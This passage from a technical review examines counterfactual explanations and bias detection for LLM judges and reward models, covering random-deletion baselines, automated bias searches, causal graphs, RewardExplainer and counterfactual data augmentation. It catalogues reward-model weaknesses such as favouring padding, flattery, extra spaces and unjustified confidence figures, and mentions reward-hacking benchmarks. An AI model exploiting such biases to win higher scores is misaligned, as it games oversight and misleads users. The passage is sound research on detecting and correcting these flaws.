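Karvonen and colleagues take their ground truth from the experiments rather than the resulting explanations, because many of the explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. They convert up to four experiments from each investigation into claims that a certain edit changes the behaviour. A claim counts as true if the behaviour's rate changed by at least 50 percentage points and false if it changed by at most 15. With 30 answers per version, the standard error of a difference is at most 13 points, so chance alone is unlikely to produce a true claim. The false claims are also plausible, since the agent chose to test them.

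The researchers then tested whether tools that read Gemma's activations would help Claude Opus 4.8 distinguish true from false claims in a set of 1,294. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a random true claim gets a higher rating than a random false one. Claude scored 0.814 from the conversation alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with each of the three tools. GPT-5.5 also did no better with the tools, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse with two of them. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them.

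Karvonen and colleagues also trained models on the results of such experiments, which made them much better at predicting the effects of edits on their own behaviour. But a different model trained on the same data predicted those effects equally well, so they found no sign of privileged self-knowledge. This conflicts with the small advantage that Mayne and colleagues measured, although the tasks differ. Karvonen and colleagues also trained a large model and a small one to write full explanations. The large model became more accurate at attributing its answers to planted hints, but the small one did not. For other behaviour, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with specific claims that were often wrong.

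### How far these results apply to judges

None of these studies explains the verdicts of a reward model or an LLM judge. The results of Madsen and colleagues varied so much between models and tasks that a method that succeeded in explaining diagnoses or answers about Wikipedia is worth trying on a judge but may not work there.

The NSG formula applies unchanged to pairwise verdicts because they have two possible outcomes. Choosing the new texts is harder, because two responses differ in wording, length, facts and layout all at once, while two patient records can differ in only one or two listed features. Real responses to the same prompts are probably the safest choice, because the judge has to grade that kind of text.

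A suitable experiment would give a predictor one comparison, the judge's verdict and a deletion set, then have it predict the judge's verdicts on new pairs. One control would leave out the deletion set, and another would replace it with random words from the same response. The random words matter because a predictor may already be able to guess which responses judges tend to prefer, just as Claude could predict much of Gemma's behaviour from the conversation alone.

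The judge's own randomness limits how high the NSG can be. Disagreement averaged 13.6% in Yagubyan's comparisons. At that rate, even someone who always predicted the majority verdict would be right only 86.4% of the time. If accuracy without explanations were 70%, the highest possible NSG would be $(86.4-70)/30$, or about 55%.

### When 30 of 100 random deletions also reverse the verdict

Suppose a search finds that deleting four words from response A, which is 100 words long, makes it lose to response B. The investigator then deletes 100 random sets of four other words with about the same total length, and A loses in 30 cases.

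The explanation is still valid, because A does lose without the four words. But the reversal hardly singles them out. The estimate of $p$ is 31/101, or about 0.31, and allowing for sampling error, between about 22% and 40% of all such deletions would reverse the verdict. At a rate of 30%, the probability that ten random sets include at least one reversal is

$$1-0.7^{10}\approx 0.97$$

A search would therefore almost certainly have found an explanation even if no word in the response had any special importance.

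The four words may still matter. A verdict is a crude measure, and it is easy to reverse when the lead is narrow. Suppose A leads by 0.3 points, the random deletions lower its score by at most 0.8, and deleting the four words lowers it by 1.5. The four words then have an unusually large effect. If deleting them lowered the score by only 0.35, the verdict would still reverse, but the effect would be no larger than that of some random deletions.

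Even the larger drop doesn't show that the content of the deleted words caused it. Some set of four words must have the largest effect, and the search may have picked this one because deleting it damages the grammar. To test this, the investigator can replace the words with fluent filler instead of deleting them. Until then, the investigator can conclude only that A loses without these four words, and that it also loses after about three in ten random deletions of the same size.

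A result of 0 in 100 would be much stronger evidence, but it would not show that the explanation is unique. If 3% of random deletions reversed the verdict, a sample of 100 would have a 5% chance of including none of them. The response has more than 3 million sets of four other words, so at that rate about 100,000 of them would also reverse the verdict.

### What to report

A report of a counterfactual explanation should state:

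- the outcome explained, the original margin or win rate, and for a judge the number of runs and the order of the responses;
- the units, the replacement and the full edited text, so that readers can look for damage;
- how many sets of each size the search tested, and how many explanations it found;
- how the investigator chose the random deletions, how many reversed the verdict, and how far they lowered the score;
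- the results of every other test, including the failures;
- whether the claim concerns this edit, this content, new texts or the model's internal computation.

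## Moving from single explanations to biases of the model

Deleting a citation can explain why one response won, but a developer who wants to repair a judge needs to know whether the judge favours citations in general. Even a confirmed preference for citations may not be a bias, since a citation can be a good reason to prefer a response.

### Pooling explanations

Explanations of different verdicts rarely contain the same words. One deletion set might be "a 2021 trial" and another "according to the WHO", so the investigator or a language model first has to group them under a label such as "cites a source".

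Counting the explanations in each group is not enough. Suppose an investigator explains 200 verdicts and 60 of the explanations involve a citation. That number depends on how many winning responses contain citations and, because one verdict can have many explanations, on which ones the search happened to return.

A better test is to return to the texts and delete the citation from every winning response that has one. Suppose there are 150 of these, and the verdict changes in 45 cases (30%). Deleting another sentence of the same length from the same responses changes it in 36 cases (24%). The 6-point difference has a standard error of about 5 points if the two results are independent, so citations may matter no more than other sentences. Jiang and colleagues do the same kind of counting for attributes chosen in advance when they calculate preference flip rates.

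An investigator who pools explanations usually tries many patterns, and some will look real by chance. If 40 patterns have no effect and each has a 5% chance of passing a test, the probability that at least one passes is

$$1-0.95^{40}\approx 0.87$$

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each pattern here would need a p-value below 0.00125. The count has to include patterns that the investigator tried and dropped. The investigator should also run the test on new texts, because a pattern suggested by the first 200 verdicts will fit those verdicts well.

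### When a preference counts as a bias

Confirming that a reward model favours some feature, such as length, is not enough to show that the preference is a bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate length bias with a one-sentence answer about the benefits of exercise and a much wordier version. But the second answer also mentions jogging, cycling, a daily duration and the stress hormone cortisol, so someone who wanted to start exercising might reasonably prefer it. A program can measure how much a reward model favours longer text, but a person still has to judge whether the additional words are useful or padding.

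One way to tell whether a preference is a bias is to compare it with people's preferences. When Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o make answers more structured, for example by turning them into lists, reward models scored the structured version higher 89.5% of the time. This preference was stronger than those for length, jargon or vagueness, but people liked structure about as much, so by this standard it was hardly a bias. Vagueness was a much clearer bias, since the reward models' choices differed from those of the majority of annotators on more than half of the pairs.

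Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, replace the people with an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Let $y_1$ and $y_0$ be versions of a response with and without attribute $A$, and let $J$ be 1 if the judge prefers the first version, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise. The attribute is a bias of reward model $R$ if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_0)\big]>0\quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[J(x,y_1,y_0)\big]<0.5$$

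This makes it easy to test hundreds of attributes, but it cannot detect biases that the judge shares, which might include a preference for flattery. The three LLM judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, including an earlier Claude model, preferred the more flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the same preference, this definition would never classify flattery as a bias.

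### Searching for biases nobody has named

Wang and colleagues used their definition to search for biases in Skywork-V2-8B, which then topped a leading benchmark for reward models. They wrote 20 topics, such as requests for the assistant's political opinions, and had language models generate prompts for each. Several open models answered the prompts, and the reward model scored the answers. Another language model then proposed attributes that were more common in the high-scoring answers. The researchers did not tell this model that the aim was to find biases.

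The program tested each attribute by having a language model rewrite responses to add or remove it. It kept the most promising attributes, asked for variations on them, and repeated the process. One chain of variations began because a sampled answer happened to contain a typo:

| Attribute | Average change in reward | Judge's win rate for the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Minor spelling errors | −0.40 | 6% |
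| Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| Extra spaces between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

Few people would have thought to test the last attribute, and no list of qualities such as clarity or helpfulness would have included it. Searching in several rounds was also useful, because the first two attributes in the chain lowered the reward.

Candidates then had to pass a test on new prompts, which used rewrites by models from three companies and a Bonferroni correction. After a manual check, 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics remained. On a final set of unseen prompts, 10 of the 17 were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge. Some of the failures may be due to the final test being stricter, but the drop from 17 to 10 is a good reason to reserve a set of texts for a final test.

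A description can be correct but too narrow. For questions about events that never happened, the search found that the reward model favoured unsourced quotations attributed to officials. Wang and colleagues suspected a broader pattern and tested invented details of any kind. These raised the reward by an average of 2.52 points, but their win rate with the judge was only 15.6%.

The search can also miss biases. When the researchers planted known biases in a reward model's scores, the first step found them most reliably if a moderate share of the sampled answers had the relevant attribute. That step can't propose an attribute that none of the sampled answers have, although later variations might. The lack of results for 13 topics is therefore weak evidence that the reward model has no biases there.

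A preference may also exist only for certain prompts. Skywork-V2-8B favoured bold text but not lists on a broad mixture of prompts. On requests for how-to guides, it strongly favoured lists too. Anyone reporting a bias should therefore state which kind of prompt it covers.

### Causal graphs from chains of edits

An LLM judge's criteria may change even more from one question to the next. So when Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) study judges in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, they build a separate explanation for each question. Each explanation is a causal graph whose variables are the judge's verdict and the concepts the judge sees in the responses. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second.

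Their method has four steps:

1. The judge compares many pairs of responses to the same question.
2. It names concepts that distinguish the cases where it chose the first response from those where it chose the second. It then labels every pair by which response, if either, each concept favours.
3. It rewrites the texts to change one concept at a time. Each accepted rewrite becomes the starting point for the next, forming a chain of counterfactuals.
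4. An algorithm infers the arrows from the labels and verdicts of all these texts.

The third step supplies combinations of concepts that are rare in the original texts. For example, if detailed responses are nearly always polite, it is hard to tell from the original data which of the two affects the score. The program accepts a rewrite only if the intended concept changed and at most one or two others changed with it. Otherwise it requests another rewrite, up to five times.

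To test a graph, Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues predicted each verdict from the concepts with an arrow pointing directly to it. They compared the accuracy of these predictions with the average accuracy when predicting from sets that left out at least one of those concepts.

| Judge | Accuracy with the graph's concepts | Average accuracy with other sets | Graph's set among the best three |
|---|---|---|---|
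| Gemini 2 Flash | 79% | 74% | 57.5% of cases |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 83% | 78% | 53.0% of cases |
| Qwen3 14B | 64% | 62% | 64.4% of cases |

A random set would be among the best three in about 12% of cases, so the graphs pick out informative concepts. But the accuracy gains are small, and some of the other sets are easy to beat because they contain very few concepts. The researchers also acknowledge that good prediction doesn't establish the direction of an arrow or confirm a longer chain of causes.

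The judge itself names the concepts, labels the texts and writes the edits, so the graph partly describes what the judge reports about its own criteria. A date label that changes its verdicts without appearing in its rationales might never become a concept. The rule for accepting rewrites may also hide strong connections. If making a response more detailed always changes the judge's labels for three other concepts, the program rejects every such rewrite, and the data contains little evidence of those effects.

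### RewardExplainer

The methods so far run new experiments to produce each explanation. *RewardExplainer*, published in September 2026, uses the results of such experiments to train a language model that can then explain new comparisons without further experiments. Its explanations, called mechanisms, are short descriptions of a behaviour, such as "Directly answers the question before providing additional context", and are not chosen from a fixed list.

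Training starts with imitation. GPT-4o reads pairs of responses, knowing which one the reward model scored higher, and suggests mechanisms that might explain the difference. A small model, such as Qwen3-4B with 4 billion parameters, learns from 4,825 of these examples to write similar ones. It then proposes several mechanisms for each of 4,000 pairs, and another language model edits the responses to test them. If $y_H$ is the response with the higher score and $y_L$ the one with the lower, mechanism $m$ passes when

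$$r(x,y_L^{+m})>r(x,y_L)\quad\text{and}\quad r(x,y_H^{-m})<r(x,y_H)$$

where $+m$ means that the edit added or strengthened the behaviour and $-m$ that it removed or weakened it. A final round of training makes the small model more likely to write mechanisms that passed and less likely to write ones that failed. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of better and worse outputs.

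In one example, the prompt is to solve $2v-24+26=0$. The correct answer is $v=-1$, and both responses get it wrong. The first gives only $v=4$, and the reward model RM-Mistral-7B scored it 2.391. The second works through two steps to reach $v=24$ and scored 4.812. The explainer proposed that the reward model gives higher scores to responses with step-by-step explanations. Adding one to the short response raised its score by 1.312, and removing the one in the long response lowered its score by 3.586. Working normally helps a reader check an answer, but here the reward model gave higher scores for incorrect working.

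The evaluation used 300 new pairs for each of three reward models, with three mechanisms per pair. The table shows the percentage of mechanisms that passed both tests. For the first row, GPT-4o chose three attributes per pair from Jiang and colleagues' predefined list.

| Source of the mechanisms | FsfairX | Skywork | RM-Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predefined attributes | 21.05% | 23.10% | 19.22% |
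| GPT-4o | 35.57% | 35.00% | 38.11% |
| Qwen3-4B after imitation | 32.33% | 27.14% | 37.96% |
| Qwen3-4B after DPO | 48.44% | 41.43% | 42.86% |

Imitation alone did no better than GPT-4o, so the gain came from training on the test outcomes. The gain was stable across three training runs for RM-Mistral, which averaged 43.8% with a standard deviation of 0.84 points, and each run beat GPT-4o by a statistically significant margin. Even so, more than half of the mechanisms failed at least one test, so the explainer's output is best treated as a suggestion to check with the same two edits.

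### How much the pass rates show

*RewardExplainer* reports no pass rate for irrelevant edits, which makes 48.44% hard to interpret. If an irrelevant edit were equally likely to raise or lower a score, a quarter of meaningless mechanisms would pass both tests. The true figure may well be higher, because the edits start from one response that scored well and one that scored badly, so almost any change could make the first worse and the second better. If irrelevant edits moved each score in the required direction 65% of the time, 42% of meaningless mechanisms would pass. The paper includes random edits but only compares their quality as rewrites. Scoring them with the reward model would have provided the missing baseline.

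The tests also don't account for the size of a change. In one example, removing an invitation to specify the type of wave lowered a score from 4.625 to 4.312, and this counts as much as a three-point drop would. Neither test requires the verdict to change, so a mechanism can pass both without being a counterfactual explanation of the preference.

Some edits add more to a response than the mechanism being tested. To test whether a reward model favours answering before giving context, the rewriter inserted "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start of a muddled response about flying cattle. The score rose from 0.297 to 3.031, but the edit had also given the response a clear, correct answer that it had lacked. The removal test isolated the order better. It moved the correct answer in the better response from the beginning to the end, and the score fell from 7.062 to 5.750.

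The rewriter's instructions for adding a behaviour were supposed to prevent such additions, since they forbid correcting mistakes or adding facts. But these rules put the predefined attributes at a disadvantage, because those attributes include correctness and informativeness, which are almost impossible to add without breaking the rules. The rules may also teach the explainer to prefer superficial behaviours. If a response won because its facts were right, a mechanism about layout would be easier to add to the losing response than one about accuracy, and so more likely to pass.

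Another difficulty is that the evaluation seems to count discarded mechanisms as failures. Before editing, a language model checks whether the behaviour is clearly present in the higher-scored response and weaker or absent in the other. If not, the program discards the mechanism. The appendix says that the pass rates cover "all valid mechanisms" without defining "valid". But most of the percentages for FsfairX correspond to whole numbers out of 900 (48.44% is 436 of them), and 900 is the total number of mechanisms for the 300 pairs, so the discarded ones seem to be included.

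That is a defensible rule, because a behaviour that both responses share can't explain why one scored higher. But it mixes the ability to describe a difference between two texts with knowledge of what the reward model rewards. Suppose inapplicable mechanisms always fail, and the two tests are independent for the rest. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the overall rates of passing the addition test, the removal test and both, the applicable share $v$ satisfies

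$$\frac{c}{v}=\frac{a}{v}\cdot\frac{b}{v},\qquad\text{so}\qquad v=\frac{ab}{c}$$

| Source, for FsfairX | Passed addition | Passed removal | Passed both | Implied applicable share | Implied pass rate among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.64% | 43.51% | 35.57% | 56% | 64% |
| Qwen3-4B after DPO | 65.33% | 58.55% | 48.44% | 79% | 61% |

On these assumptions, the trained explainer's whole advantage would come from writing more mechanisms that apply. The last two columns are only illustrative, because the tests are probably not fully independent. A behaviour that the reward model really favours should tend to pass both. A separate result does suggest that the explainer improved at describing differences. When an LLM judge was asked which response better matched a mechanism, it chose the higher-scored one 91.56% of the time for the trained explainer's mechanisms and 74.56% for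 GPT-4o's. Reporting the number of inapplicable mechanisms would show how much of the gain comes from writing more applicable ones.

The explainer also learned from the same criterion that the evaluation applies. The pairs were new and a different OpenAI model wrote the edits, so memorised answers can't explain the gain. But the explainer may have learned which descriptions lead to successful edits regardless of the reward model. Training it on one reward model's results and testing its mechanisms on another would check this. If the mechanisms passed just as often, the explainer would have learned what reward models generally score highly, and nothing specific to the one it was trained to explain.

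### From mechanisms to candidate biases

*RewardExplainer* summarised what RM-Mistral favours overall by generating mechanisms for 100 pairs, grouping those with similar wording, and having language models merge the groups into 15 general preferences. One is for direct answers with few digressions, and another is for adding background and wider implications. Each may hold for different prompts, but the summary doesn't include how often or for which prompts, so readers can't use it to predict which of two new responses would score higher.

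The search for biases was more selective. It used 50 pairs per reward model and kept a mechanism only if it passed both tests and the reward model had disagreed with the human annotators about the pair. If a reward model agreed with people on 80% of the pairs, only 10 would be left. GPT-5.5 then filtered and merged the results, leaving six candidate biases for RM-Mistral:

- padding;
- polished or prestigious wording;
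- repeating the user's own details back to them;
- widening the scope beyond the question;
- more assertive wording;
- precise statements of uncertainty.

Disagreement with people shows that the verdict was questionable, but it doesn't show that this mechanism was at fault. A response can include a useful estimate of uncertainty and still lose with annotators because of a factual error elsewhere. In the paper's illustration of the last bias, a response gives "roughly 80–90% confidence" in a forecast, although nothing in the prompt supports that figure. Rewarding a confidence figure is a bias only if the figure is unjustified. GPT-5.5 made the final decision about which mechanisms were biases, so these candidates need to be checked by people and tested on more texts.

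### Training on counterfactual pairs

Reward models can pick up biases from their training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined a sample of 2,500 training pairs and found that when only one response contained a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the five features they studied had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's preferences and +0.36 with a reward model's, so the model favoured features that people on average slightly disliked.

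Their remedy, counterfactual data augmentation, adds training pairs in which the worse response has the feature. They took pairs where neither response had it, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and trained the reward models to keep preferring the other one. Each feature needed 500 to 1,000 such pairs. The table shows the changes in percentage points, averaged over four reward models.

| Feature | Change in preference for the feature | Change in disagreement with people | 95% interval for disagreement |
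|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

The training clearly helped with vagueness and jargon. For length, the reward models chose the longer version less often, which brought their overall rate closer to people's, but they disagreed with people about nearly as many pairs as before. For flattery and structure, disagreement may have risen. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, because before the training the reward models already chose the flattering version less often than people did and the structured version about as often.

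The form of the training pairs makes overcorrection likely. Let $k$ be the margin by which the better response would win without the feature, and let $w$ be the number of points that the feature adds to the worse one. The training loss and its slope are

$$L=-\log\sigma(k-w),\qquad \frac{dL}{dw}=1-\sigma(k-w)>0$$

The slope is always positive, so training keeps lowering $w$ past zero, and the reward model starts to penalise the feature. With $k=1$, the slope at $w=0$ is still 0.27. Ordinary preference data can counteract this if it includes good responses with the feature. Adding the feature to both responses in some pairs would also help, because a constant penalty would then cancel out.

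Correcting one feature at a time barely changed average scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. Correcting length, jargon and vagueness together lowered them by only about 0.9%.

*RewardExplainer* used similar pairs to correct the biases it had found. GPT-4o added a bias to the rejected response, then checked in a separate call that the preferred response was still better and did not have the bias. This left between 528 and 811 pairs per reward model. The researchers trained one copy of each reward model on these pairs mixed with an equal number of ordinary pairs and, for comparison, another copy on the same total number of ordinary pairs. RewardHackBench tests resistance to responses that exploit a reward model's weaknesses, and JudgeBench tests general ability.

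| Reward model | Benchmark | Before | Ordinary data only | With counterfactual pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.22 | 74.77 | 77.84 |
| FsfairX | JudgeBench | 58.57 | 59.43 | 60.29 |
| RM-Mistral | RewardHackBench | 70.22 | 76.22 | 78.70 |
| RM-Mistral | JudgeBench | 63.51 | 61.60 | 62.18 |
| Skywork | RewardHackBench | 76.94 | 77.56 | 77.97 |
| Skywork | JudgeBench | 70.69 | 71.47 | 70.29 |

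Ordinary data produced more than half of each gain on RewardHackBench. For FsfairX, it added 4.55 of the 7.62 points, and the counterfactual pairs added the other 3.07. For Skywork, the pairs added only 0.41 points, which is about four answers if the benchmark has 967 items, as its category scores imply. On JudgeBench, RM-Mistral and Skywork fell 1.33 and 0.40 points below their starting scores, though RM-Mistral lost more with ordinary data alone.

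Several of RM-Mistral's candidate biases concern style, but in the benchmark's style category it scored no better with the counterfactual pairs (75.13) than with ordinary data (75.65). The same was true of the other two reward models. The counterfactual pairs did improve overall robustness for FsfairX and RM-Mistral, but these results don't show that they did so by removing the biases that the explainer had identified.

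*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* also adds training data, but Wang and colleagues classify its approach as bias-agnostic, meaning that developers don't have to name a bias first. The approach therefore avoids relying on an incomplete list of biases, but it still depends on accurate rewrites.

Developers can also correct a reward model without retraining it. *BiasReducer* (2026) changes only the last layer. It finds a direction in the model's internal state for each predefined attribute, then determines which attributes to correct, and by how much, for each new data set. Fein and colleagues report that a similar internal correction reduces some biases without lowering the quality of the scores, but they class other failures as resistant to linear corrections. For both methods, developers need to know what to correct. As with the training pairs, this requires a pattern that holds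 on new texts and a judgment that the reward model should ignore it.
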